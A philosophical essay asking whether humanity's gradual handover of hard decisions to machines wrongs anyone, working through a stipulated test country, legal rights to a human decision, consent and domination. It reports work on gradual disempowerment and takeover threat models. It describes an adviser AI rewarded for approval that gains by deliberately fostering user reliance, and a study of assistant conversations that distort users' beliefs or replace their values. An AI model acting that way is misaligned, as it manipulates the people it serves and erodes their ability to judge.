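# Does Humanity's Loss of Judgment Wrong Anyone, or Only Make the World Worse?

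## What does it mean for humanity to stop judging, and for someone to be wronged by it?

Courts, hospitals, schools and local councils regularly face cases that their rules do not settle. A family judge decides which parent a child will live with, a doctor decides whether another round of chemotherapy is worth what it will put the patient through, and a council with money for one project chooses between a clinic and a bridge. These people exercise human judgment, which means deciding a case that no rule settles by weighing the reasons on each side, and answering for the result. Software already helps to sift job applicants and analyse legal documents, and several researchers have asked what would follow if people gave up nearly all such work to machines. Part of that question is moral. If people across a society stopped judging and forgot how, would that wrong someone, who would then have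 a complaint, or would it only make the world worse, as the death of an old craft or language might?

Each part of the definition rules something out. A tax clerk who applies the published rate is not judging, because the rule has already settled the case. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two applicants is not judging either, because they weigh no reasons. A consultant who recommends a course of action and never faces the people affected has weighed the reasons but does not answer for the result. Answering for a decision means giving one's reasons to the people affected, taking the blame if the decision was bad, and accepting that someone may overturn it. The definition covers bad judgment as well as good, and many people judge badly, which is a large part of the appeal of machines.

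### Three losses

People can stop making decisions without losing the ability to make them. Doctors who accept a machine's recommendation every time have stopped deciding, though any of them could start again. This is not obviously bad, since everyone relies on experts for something. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use large language models, distinguishes deference from what it calls "situational disempowerment" and does not treat deference as a problem in itself.

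It is different when people can no longer decide. The skill comes from practice, usually under someone who already has it, and a generation that has only read a machine's verdicts will not have learned it. For the rest of this argument, a society has lost its judgment when its people no longer make such decisions and no longer could.

People who have handed over their decisions may or may not be able to take them back. A society that lost the skill of judging might recover it, given teachers and patience. A society might also keep the skill and still be stuck, if its institutions had become too fast or too complex for any human official to manage. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence combined with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Delegation, dependence and temporary interruptions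 do not meet that definition on their own. They add that formal authority could survive after effective influence had gone, so a law that still allowed people to overrule the machines would be weak evidence that they could do so in practice.

Losing judgment is also not quite the same as losing control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count the inability to set or re-set goals as one way of losing it. They also hold that control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A country could still choose its broad aims, such as shorter hospital waits or fewer wrongful convictions, long after it had no living citizen able to decide a hard custody case.

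### How it could happen without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through a long series of sensible-looking steps, without machines ever seizing control.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want. People secure some of this by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but much of it comes from the fact that these systems cannot run without people. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and tend to be more independent of their citizens. Officials and soldiers can also resist orders, and people use discretion when they apply even rigid statutes to particular cases.

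If machines become better and cheaper substitutes for people, people are no longer needed, and the pressure to serve them disappears. No one has to intend this. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment," which bears directly on judgment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and employers have less reason to train them. The skill then begins to disappear before machines have fully replaced it, which makes the replacement more necessary.

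Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the different parts of society will correct each other. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. That relieves the economic problem but shifts the burden to politics, because citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it and have lost one of their ways of influencing it.

Disempowerment can be "absolute", where people struggle to meet basic needs, or "relative". In the relative case, people may be rich and well governed, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services, but they have less and less say in decisions. Politicians would ask machines what legislation to pass and even what the law currently is, and anyone who tried to review a machine's decision might need another machine to do it.

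This argument describes a chain of plausible incentives without assigning probabilities. The oil states offer some historical support, but they still have human judges, officials and police. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, says in its briefing *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. Kulveit and colleagues call the endpoint an existential catastrophe, and hold that even a version with no fall in living standards would be an enormous loss of human potential. These are claims about how bad the outcome would be, and their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone in particular would have a complaint about it.

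### The test case

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is poorly suited to answering the moral question, because too much goes wrong in it at once. They expect institutions to drift away from what people want and competition to push aside anyone who resists. If such a future seems wrong, the reason may be the neglect or the pressure rather than the loss of judgment.

Imagine a country in which neither occurs. In year 0 its courts, clinics, schools and councils begin to pass their hard decisions to machines. Nobody orders them to. Patients prefer the clinics where machines decide, litigants agree to let machines hear their cases, and councillors who propose the change win their elections. Every step improves the results the country measures: fewer convictions collapse on appeal, doctors miss fewer cancers, and fewer pupils drop out. Young people expect the change to continue and train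 for other work.

| Year | What has happened | Who can still decide hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decisions begin to pass to machines | Adults with the usual training and experience |
| 20 | The last people to learn finish, aged 25 | Those people and their elders |
| 40 | The last learners turn 45 | No one under 45 |
| About 100 | The last learners have died | No one |

This country is the test case, and its good results and free choices are stipulated to rule out other explanations. If we judge that something is wrong there, the reason can't be bad outcomes, because the measured outcomes are better, or coercion, because people chose freely. Any remaining complaint must concern the loss of judgment.

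The case stipulates only that *measured* results improve. Stipulating that everything of value improved would settle the question in advance, since the practice of judging might itself be valuable, and its loss would not appear in hospital statistics. Likewise, the choices are free only for those who make them. A girl born in year 0 would have finished her training in year 25, but the last course ended five years earlier, and she had no say in that. The case also leaves open whether the loss is permanent. No law forbids the country to take its decisions back, and in year 40 it still has plenty of people who could teach, but in year 100 it has only their records. Its people might or might not be able to work the skill out again, as human beings once did without teachers.

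A critic may object that no real country would be so lucky. That is probably true, and certainly true if Kulveit and colleagues are right. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because neglect or coercion in a real transition would give people grounds for complaint in addition to any that the test case reveals.

### Is this disempowerment?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. He writes about machines that actively seize power, and he mostly leaves aside how undesirable each kind would be, but his distinctions also apply to humanity's loss of judgment.

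*Domination* means holding illegitimate power over someone, where power over a person is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who has power over the players but plainly does not disempower them. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The machines in the test case, or whoever runs them, also have power over people, since a parent who loses the custody case gives up the child. Whether that power is legitimate is much less clear. Like the coach's power, it began with consent and brings benefits, but by year 60 most of the people subject to it have never consented to it.

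*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful pursuits. People in the test case keep nearly all of that power. They count as incapacitated only if deciding hard cases is part of a flourishing life, a view some philosophers would accept and others would find somewhat lofty.

*Disenfranchisement*, the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, comes closest to the loss of judgment, but either can occur without the other. Under a foreign occupation, a people may have no say over its future while village elders still settle hard disputes about land and inheritance. In the test case, citizens may vote on the country's aims but be unable, even together, to settle one such dispute. The loss of judgment therefore needs to be assessed separately from disempowerment in general.

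### Harm, wronging and rights

To harm someone is to set back their interests. A new bakery that takes half of an old baker's customers harms him. Philosophers disagree about how to measure a setback, and Rabenberg's *Harm* lists the main accounts. On the counterfactual account, harm leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the historical account, it leaves them worse off than they were before. Seana Shiffrin defines harm without a comparison, as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will or is very far from it.

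The choice between these accounts matters for the test case. A man who is 30 in year 40 and never learned to decide a hard case has not lost anything he once had, so the historical account finds no harm. The counterfactual account compares his life with the one he would have led had the country gone on judging, and in that life the courts and clinics would have served him worse. This comparison also faces the non-identity problem, that a choice cannot make people worse off if they would not have existed without it. On Shiffrin's account, much depends on how his condition relates to his will, and he may be perfectly content. He could still be harmed, but the harm is not obvious.

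Wronging someone differs from harming them, because it gives that particular person a complaint of their own. The old baker has lost money, but he has no complaint against his competitor, who owed him no protection from competition. Now suppose that Anna's friend secretly reads her diary, puts it back and tells no one, and nothing comes of it. It is hard to say which of Anna's interests has suffered, but the friend has still wronged her by breaching a duty owed to her. Any apology should be made to Anna, and only Anna can forgive the friend.

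Duties of this kind come paired with rights. If Anna lends her neighbour £50 until Friday, the neighbour has a duty to repay her, and Anna has a claim-right to the money. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that these are two descriptions of a single relation. A claim-right is always held against someone, who must do something or refrain from something. So anyone who asserts a right to the survival of human judgment has to say who bears the duty and what it requires.

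Philosophers have two main theories of what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another. On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, a person has a right when one of their interests is important enough to place someone else under a duty. Anna's interest in getting her money back is enough. On the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, a person has a right when they control someone else's duty. Anna has that control because she can insist on payment or let the neighbour off. She has a right on both theories, but the theories differ about babies. A baby has very important interests, so it has rights on the interest theory. Because it cannot insist on a duty or waive one, a strict will theorist has to say that adults' duties concerning it do not give it rights.

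That dispute affects how we assess the test case. An interest theorist will ask whether anyone's interest in the survival of judgment is great enough to justify burdening other people, who might have to keep training in judgment or submitting to it even though it produces worse results. A will theorist will ask who had the power to waive the duty, if there was one. Those who freely handed over their decisions seem to have waived any claims they had, but they could not waive other people's claims.

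Some duties, called undirected duties, are owed to no one in particular. Most people think that well-off people ought to give something to charity, but no particular charity can demand the money as its due, and a rich miser who gives nothing does wrong without wronging Oxfam. Some would also count the duty not to destroy great works of art as undirected.

There may also be bad things that involve no breach of duty and no victim. A storm might bring down a thousand-year-old yew in a wood that nobody visits. If this makes the world worse even though no one is worse off, the tree's fall is an impersonal bad. Defenders of the person-affecting view deny that impersonal bads exist, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. They can still explain why the yew's fall troubles us by saying that we are thinking of walkers who might have enjoyed it, or of the creatures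 that lived in it.

### Evils with and without a grievance

A distinction from the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg fits this question well. He was writing about the dispute between H. L. A. Hart and the judge Patrick Devlin over whether the state may punish immorality as such. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) divides the evils that human beings bring about into two classes. Grievance evils give some person grounds for a personal complaint. They include wrongful injuries, violations of rights, and freeloading that takes advantage of someone without setting back their interests. He calls the rest free-floating evils. They wrong no one in particular, so no one can voice them as a grievance or claim protection from them.

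His examples of free-floating evils are private and consensual incest between adults, pandering to debased tastes for profit, and defaming people long dead. He doubts that any example would convince everybody, and he does not commit himself to the view that such evils exist. His caution is sensible, since readers will be tempted to look for a victim in each case. Perhaps defamation does wrong the dead, or pandering wrongs the customers. The same temptation arises with the loss of judgment, because people who feel strongly that something is wrong tend to assume that it wronged somebody. That temptation may or may not be a good guide.

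Feinberg, however, sorts only evils that we can attribute to individual human beings, which excludes epidemics and natural disasters. The loss in the test case results from millions of small choices, hardly any of which made a difference alone. To call it a grievance evil or a free-floating one, we first have to find an agent who caused it, such as the council that closed the last training course or a whole generation acting together. If no such agent exists, the loss is more like the fallen yew.

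### Four possible answers

These distinctions leave four things that one might say about the test case.

1. *It wrongs persons.* Somebody had a claim-right that others breached, and so has a complaint. The candidates are the people whom machines judge, the people who gave up judging, those who shared in the practice and wanted it to continue, and those who came too late to learn. The answer can hold for one group and fail for another.

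2. *It is wrong but wrongs no one.* People had an undirected duty to keep judgment alive, much as they may have one to preserve great works of art, and they neglected it. In Feinberg's terms they brought about a free-floating evil.

3. *It is bad but not wrong.* Nobody breached a duty, and yet something regrettable happened. It might be bad for particular people who nevertheless have no complaint, like the old baker. Or it might be an impersonal bad, as value conservatives could argue, who hold that there is reason to keep a valuable thing even when something better could replace it. The person-affecting view excludes the impersonal version but leaves the baker's version standing.

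4. *It is neither bad nor wrong.* The country exchanged a demanding and error-prone practice for better decisions, and its people are right not to miss it. Even writers who worry about disempowerment leave room for something like this: 80,000 Hours grant that some versions of it could look like a utopia, in which people flourish under the management of benevolent machines. Anyone who accepts this answer has to hold that nothing of importance escaped the country's measurements.

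## Are the people whom machines judge wronged?

In year 60 of the test case, Daniel and his former wife each want their daughter to live with them. The family court no longer has human judges. A machine reads the file, interviews all three and rules for the mother. Daniel is the decision subject, the person about whom a decision is made, and he may feel that somebody has wronged him. He will struggle to argue that the machine decided badly, because it outperforms the old judges on every measure the country keeps. But he might say that a human being should have decided, or that he shouldn't have to live under a machine's rule. If he has a claim-right of either kind, he presumably holds it against the state that runs the courts.

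### The right to a human decision

European Union law already contains something like the right Daniel wants. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, national legislation and consent, though in some of these cases people can still ask a human to intervene and can contest the result.

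The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks the right to a human decision is becoming a new human right. *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) defines a human right as one that everybody has, that nobody can lose through their status or conduct, and that states must protect, including against companies. Shany finds versions of the right to a human decision in a French law of 1978, a Chinese law of 2021 and an African Union convention that came into force in 2023. Lawmakers have defended it as a protection against arbitrary power, discrimination and the indignity of being replaced by one's "data shadow". Shany finds it hard to derive the right from privacy, free expression or due process, so he treats it as an addition to the existing list of human rights.

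His survey is good evidence that governments increasingly accept the right, though he notes that they disagree about its content. Some laws ban certain automated decisions, while others let people opt out or appeal. But Daniel's moral complaint depends on whether the reasons behind these laws are sound.

### Accuracy and dignity

One reason to want human judgment is that a person might notice what a machine has missed. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

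In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq discusses Taylor's case and denies that it supports a general right to human review. Reviewers introduce mistakes as well as removing them. Undeserving applicants, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too, and some will win. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate overall.

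Huq adds that a mistake does not by itself show that anyone was wronged, since criminal courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people. That inference seems hasty, because an innocent prisoner surely has some complaint even against a careful court. But he would have the same complaint whether a person or a machine made the mistake, so it does not support a right to a human decision.

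Huq is equally sceptical about dignity. A hearing before a hurried official who may dislike you, and who airs your failings in public, can be more humiliating than a machine's verdict. He suspects that we want a human to judge us partly out of habit, and that our children may not share that wish. Officials also often give no reasons for their decisions. The police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court turns away most appeals, without explaining why. And a machine's designers had reasons for choosing its goals and data.

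This last point is weaker than the others. The designers' reasons may explain why the machine gives so much weight to a child's schooling, but none of the designers had considered Daniel's daughter.

Daniel might also object that the machine judged him by statistics about other fathers. Huq gives this objection limited weight, using the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who sees the screen has a different sort of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if it had been showing one. Evidence like the friend's is better for deciding whether someone did something and deserves blame for it, though it isn't needed for predictions. But a machine can have this sort of evidence too, and the one in Daniel's case interviewed him.

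### Someone who bears the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), offers an argument that would hold even if the machine always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply because they are moral agents. She argues that a man sentenced to life in prison is entitled to have someone make that judgment her own, understand what it will do to his particular life, and tell him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and an official who reads out a machine's verdict does not do it. Susienka doubts that letting officials override the machine would help much, since they will rarely do so under pressure.

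Susienka thinks machines cannot bear the weight either, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. Someone might reply that later machines will be different, but she also argues that doctors and judges have duties arising from their relationships with particular patients and defendants. Even if a machine could take such a duty seriously, it would still be unclear whether people should hand it over to one.

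This is Daniel's best case for a human judge. It fits the definition of human judgment, since a person who bears the weight also answers for the decision, and it doesn't rely on bad results, which the test case rules out. But it requires more than a human decision. A magistrate with forty cases to finish before lunch may not bear the weight of any of them, and the people in front of her then have the same complaint as Daniel. Huq's example of a humiliating hearing shows that a court could honour a right to a human decision and still treat people with contempt, but it doesn't show that they were owed no respect.

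Susienka concedes that some people may prefer a machine, such as those biased courts have treated badly, and she does not think anyone should stop them. If they ask for a machine and get one, it is hard to see who has failed to respect them. Her argument is therefore most convincing for people who wanted a human to answer to them and could not get one, which includes Daniel if he asked for one.

### A right to a better decision

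In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis and concludes that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. He mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. The result is striking, but much less is at stake in these disputes than in a child custody case.

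Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. Such a right would reverse Daniel's complaint. If everyone subject to a decision had a claim-right to the best decision available, a family court that kept its human judges would wrong the families before it. The courts in the test case would have done what they owed litigants by removing the judges.

Neither writer goes that far. Huq limits his argument to decisions that officials make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as bail and welfare claims. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and Coglianese makes a similar exception for fundamental choices of value. Most cases that call for human judgment involve such questions, and custody cases certainly do, so their arguments do little to answer Daniel's complaint.

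They might answer that this limit is technical and that the test case rules it out, but the test case does so only in part. The country can count how many children run away or how many parents come back to court, and the machine may improve both figures. But no rule settles whether those are the right things to count.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl makes the most sweeping criticism of the legal right in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He considers the motives behind Article 22, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop relying only on a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each automated decision, and to secure human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", with other ways for people to frame and contest what machines decide. His criticism is of the law, and a law can fail to protect people from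 a real wrong, as laws against fraud often do. Susienka could therefore accept his conclusion and still hold that Daniel was wronged.

### Being ruled

Daniel's other complaint was about living under a machine's rule. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has studied complaints of this kind, which can arise even when nobody is worse off. In Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a boss has good business reasons to fire an employee and equally good reasons to keep him, so firing him would not wrong him. Yet it seems wrong for the boss to tell the employee that he will be fired unless he washes the boss's car, even though this, if anything, gives the employee another option. Kolodny explains this by saying that people have claims against inferiority, or claims not to be set below another person in a social hierarchy.

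A person may stand below another because the other has more power over them, can give orders that people generally obey, or enjoys more respect and courtesy. Kolodny thinks these relations hold only between individual human beings, so it would be a category mistake to ask whether you are the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, Procter & Gamble or a force of nature. The same seems true of a machine. If no person stands behind the machine that decided Daniel's case, Daniel is nobody's inferior in that courtroom. He may even have gained something, since the machine replaced a human judge who had considerable power over him.

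The complaint applies again if somebody controls the machine. Kolodny notes that a slave owned collectively by a family can be inferior to each member of the family. Similarly, if a dozen engineers can change how much weight the custody machine gives to income, and Daniel has no comparable power over them, he is inferior to those engineers. Putting the machine under fair public control might satisfy him, and it would not require anyone to learn how to decide a custody case.

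Republican philosophers, who take their name from ancient Rome, have a broader complaint. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their choices at will. Unlike Bales's definition, which depended on whether power was legitimate, this one depends on whether anything checks it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker is still dominated, because they speak only with the employer's permission. They might not even know the employer has this power, so people in the test case could be dominated while feeling perfectly content.

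Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, though the agent can be a group, such as a council or a state. Strangers could always band together against you, but that possibility does not mean that they dominate you now. Whether Daniel is dominated therefore depends on what kind of thing the machine is.

Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A machine that settles thousands of different custody disputes might well qualify. To dominate anyone, it would also have to be aware of its power and free of effective checks. Citizens in the test case may still vote on its aims, but that is a weak check if nobody can tell whether a given ruling serves those aims. If the machine is not an agent and nobody controls it, then no one dominates Daniel, though he may have suffered a serious loss, as a farmer does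 when his fields flood.

Machines might reduce domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that government by algorithm can protect people from officials by removing their discretion in applying the law. Sparks and Jayaram accept that algorithms could also make domination worse. Human judgment requires discretion, so on this argument a country could lose its judgment and become freer. The argument is strongest against officials whom nobody can overrule. A judge who must give reasons, and whose rulings can be overturned by a higher court, has much less power to interfere at will.

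### Would these complaints add up to the loss?

If Daniel and every other decision subject in his position are right on every point, a great many people in the country are wronged. Even then, the loss of judgment is not the sum of their complaints.

Catherine Taylor's case shows that a decision can wrong someone even while human judgment flourishes. If the housing agency relied on a careless background check, it wronged her, and even Huq thinks she could fairly ask whether the system was flawed. But she lived in a country full of judges, doctors and caseworkers who decided hard cases every day. Human judges can wrong people too, as the magistrate with forty cases may.

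The loss can also happen without any of these wrongs. Suppose every litigant in the test case has had a legal right to a human judge since year 0. Each year 10,000 custody cases reach the courts, and in every one the parents choose the machine because it is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. If they have validly waived their right, the courts have breached no duty to them. Trainee judges still have no cases to learn from, and the last course closes in year 20, as before.

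Huq calls Article 22 a "retail" right because it attaches to individuals one at a time, and he doubts that wider social interests should depend on whether individuals happen to use it. If 200 couples a year insisted on a human judge, the skill of judging might survive in the family courts, but only as a by-product of what those couples wanted, and they could change their minds. An Oxford talk announced on OxTalks similarly suggested that principles of justice that don't reduce to individual rights may often achieve more of what people want from a right to a human decision.

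A country could satisfy everyone who is judged there even if its own people had lost the ability to judge. It might fly in fifty foreign judges to hear anyone who asked. Daniel would then have someone to face him and answer for the ruling, but none of his compatriots could have done the judge's job.

Suppose there are no foreign judges, and in year 100 a woman asks for the human hearing that the law still guarantees her. The court has nobody who can conduct it. She may well have a complaint, perhaps against the state for promising a hearing and then losing the means to provide one. But the country had lost its capacity for judgment before she asked. The parents whose choices emptied the training courses had no complaint as decision subjects, because they got the hearings they wanted.

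## If people hand over their judgment willingly and step by step, is anyone wronged?

Both judges and litigants give up judging in the test case. Suppose Ruth has heard family cases for fifteen years. In year 10 she agrees to pass her hard cases to the machine and takes a better-paid job running the court's offices. By year 25 she is out of practice and could not confidently decide a difficult custody case. If anyone wronged Ruth, they did so with her agreement.

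According to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, a willing person is not wronged. A punch in the street would wrong a boxer, but a fair punch in the ring does not, because he released his opponent from the duty not to hit him when he agreed to the fight. Likewise, if the state had a duty to let Ruth go on judging, she released it from that duty.

But her agreement doesn't settle whether a colleague who wanted to carry on was wronged. It also counts only if she understood roughly what she was agreeing to and could have refused. And some philosophers think certain rights are inalienable, meaning that people cannot give them up even by a free and informed choice, though they may choose not to use them. A citizen can stay at home on polling day, for example, but she cannot sign away her vote in every future election. If the right to use one's own judgment is like this, Ruth may have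 been wronged even though she agreed.

### Kant on renouncing enlightenment

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant describes people who rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. He calls this immaturity, the inability to use one's understanding without someone else's guidance. He blames laziness and cowardice, along with the guardians who encourage both. Eventually these people really cannot think for themselves, because nobody has let them try. Kant believes they would learn after a few falls, as children learn to walk. But mistakes made while learning can also hurt other people, as when a trainee judge gets a family's case wrong.

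Kant then imagines a church assembly that wants to bind its members by oath to an unchangeable creed. He asks whether a people could impose such a law on itself. He thinks it could accept a temporary arrangement if everyone stayed free to criticise it in print and the people could later replace it. But a contract that ruled out improvement for ever would be void even if parliaments ratified it, because he believes that human beings are meant to progress. He concludes that a man may postpone his own enlightenment for a short time, but that renouncing it for himself, and even more for later generations, violates people's rights.

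Without the words "for himself", the argument would not apply to Ruth. Another English version, Kant's *What is Enlightenment?*, mentions only posterity here, but the German text includes "for himself" as well.

If Ruth did renounce her own understanding, she may have wronged herself. In *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation*, Schulting reads Kant as holding that every adult has a duty to use their capacity to understand, and connects this duty with the innate right to freedom. On his reading, Kant doesn't object to people taking expert advice, as long as they keep the final authority to decide what to believe.

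A duty to oneself is puzzling, however. Anna can let her neighbour off the £50 he owes her, so Ruth should be able to let herself off a duty she owes to herself. Kant's reply in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) was, roughly, that we owe such duties to the humanity in our own person, which we are not free to sign away. Readers who don't share his picture of the person may find this unconvincing. A strict will theorist would add that if nobody can waive the duty, it doesn't give anyone a right.

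Kant may instead have meant that renunciation wrongs other people. This is plausible for the church assembly, whose oath would bind successors who had not agreed to it. Or he may have meant that it wrongs humanity as a whole. The German word he uses, *Menschheit*, can mean either the human race or the quality that makes someone human. If he meant the human race, Ruth's duty looks much more like an undirected one.

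Kant's argument also covers less of the test case than it first seems to. He thinks people must always be free to use their reason in public, by which he means writing as a scholar for the reading public. He allows much tighter limits on how people use their reason in an official post. An officer must obey orders, for instance, but may later publish his criticisms of them. Ruth exercised her judgment in an official post, so a country that let machines settle custody cases but left everybody free to attack the rulings in print would seem to meet Kant's requirement.

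In year 10 the freedom to criticise is worth a good deal, because many readers know what deciding a hard case involves. In year 100 people are just as free to criticise, but none of them has ever decided a hard case, and it isn't clear how good their criticisms would be. Yet nobody in the country, including Ruth, ever renounced anything by an oath or a contract that could be declared void. People put off learning to judge, year after year, until nobody was left to teach them.

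### Mill and the slavery contract

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill usually wants to leave people alone in choices that mainly concern themselves, out of respect for their liberty. But this man would be using his liberty once to give up all later use of it, so respect for liberty is no reason to hold him to the contract.

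Mill's conclusion is more modest than Kant's, because Mill does not need to show that the man has wronged himself or broken a duty. The man can go on working for his master and leave when he changes his mind.

Ruth never signed a promise to stop judging for good. If she had, Mill's argument would give the courts a good reason to ignore it. But by year 25 she can't go back because she is out of practice. A court can free a slave by refusing to enforce his contract, but it can't restore Ruth's skill that way.

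Extending Mill's argument to every choice that people cannot undo would void too many choices. A violinist who gives up music at twenty to study medicine will probably never be a soloist, but nobody thinks her decision is void. She has closed off one kind of life and can still choose among many others, whereas the slave has given up choosing altogether. Ruth's position is closer to the violinist's.

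### The happy slave

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the comparison with slavery further. He imagines artificial general intelligence, a machine that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, and supposes that it acts in humanity's best interests. People could insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results, or obey the machine and live better as something like its slaves. He holds that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy, which he defines as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life.

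Krook supports this with the example of the "happy slave." Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh, claimed that slaves were happy and that their happiness justified keeping them enslaved. Krook answers with the testimony of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

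Douglass's testimony is excellent evidence that the slaveholders were wrong about the people they owned, but it isn't evidence that nobody could be happy after handing their decisions to a machine. If Ruth says she is happier in her new job, there is no obvious reason to disbelieve her.

Krook would do better to drop the claim about happiness. Even if a slave had really been happy, his owner would still have wronged him by holding him by force and treating him as property. So the contentment of the people in the test case does not prove that nobody has wronged them.

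To show that somebody *has* wronged them, though, Krook would need something equivalent to the slave owner's force, and Ruth's case has nothing like it. Slaves did not agree to their condition, and the law helped owners recover those who ran away. Ruth agreed to give up her cases and can leave her job whenever she wants. She still decides where to live, whom to marry and how to vote. What she gave up was mostly power over other people's lives, since none of the custody cases was about her. The comparison with slavery fits better for someone who lets a machine choose his career, his wife and his meals, but even he could stop listening to it unless he had lost the ability to choose.

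Krook also compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone considered unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. A person whose guardian makes every decision gets little practice in making her own, and she may find it hard to show that she no longer needs a guardian. Nobody imposed such an arrangement on Ruth, but people who enter one freely could end up with the same difficulty.

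In another of Krook's examples, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to his best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The owner wanted a safe car, and in one sense he got one, but it is much less clear that he agreed to being refused the trip.

### Did they know what they were giving up?

People tend to accept a machine's help one task at a time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The driver was free to ignore each direction, but Oberman points out that this freedom does not prevent reliance from growing over time.

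Oberman models this with a simple equation. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the machine's advice. After each round of advice,

new ε = (1 − δ) × old ε + η × (1 − old ε),

where η measures how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. To take some invented figures, let η be 0.1 and δ be 0.02. Someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 19% after two and about 60% after ten. If the advice then stops building reliance, it takes about 34 further rounds for that 60% to fall by half.

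An adviser rewarded for approval in each round can gain by deliberately building reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the adviser gains from this in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. The analysis is purely mathematical and uses no data about actual people. It also leaves out the loss of skill, because Oberman measures the person's losses against an unaided ability that never declines.

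*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic. The study used Claude models to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The models' ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, though the scale had only four levels.

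Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. People asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and often accepted the answer without argument. These questions are small, but they take judgment because no rule settles matters such as whether to forgive a husband.

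The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. But ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't their own. Some regretted sending messages the machine had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me."

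This weakens the case for treating people's approval at the time as informed consent, but doesn't refute it. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. The researchers also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. Someone who understands the risk and still wants to defer has given valid consent.

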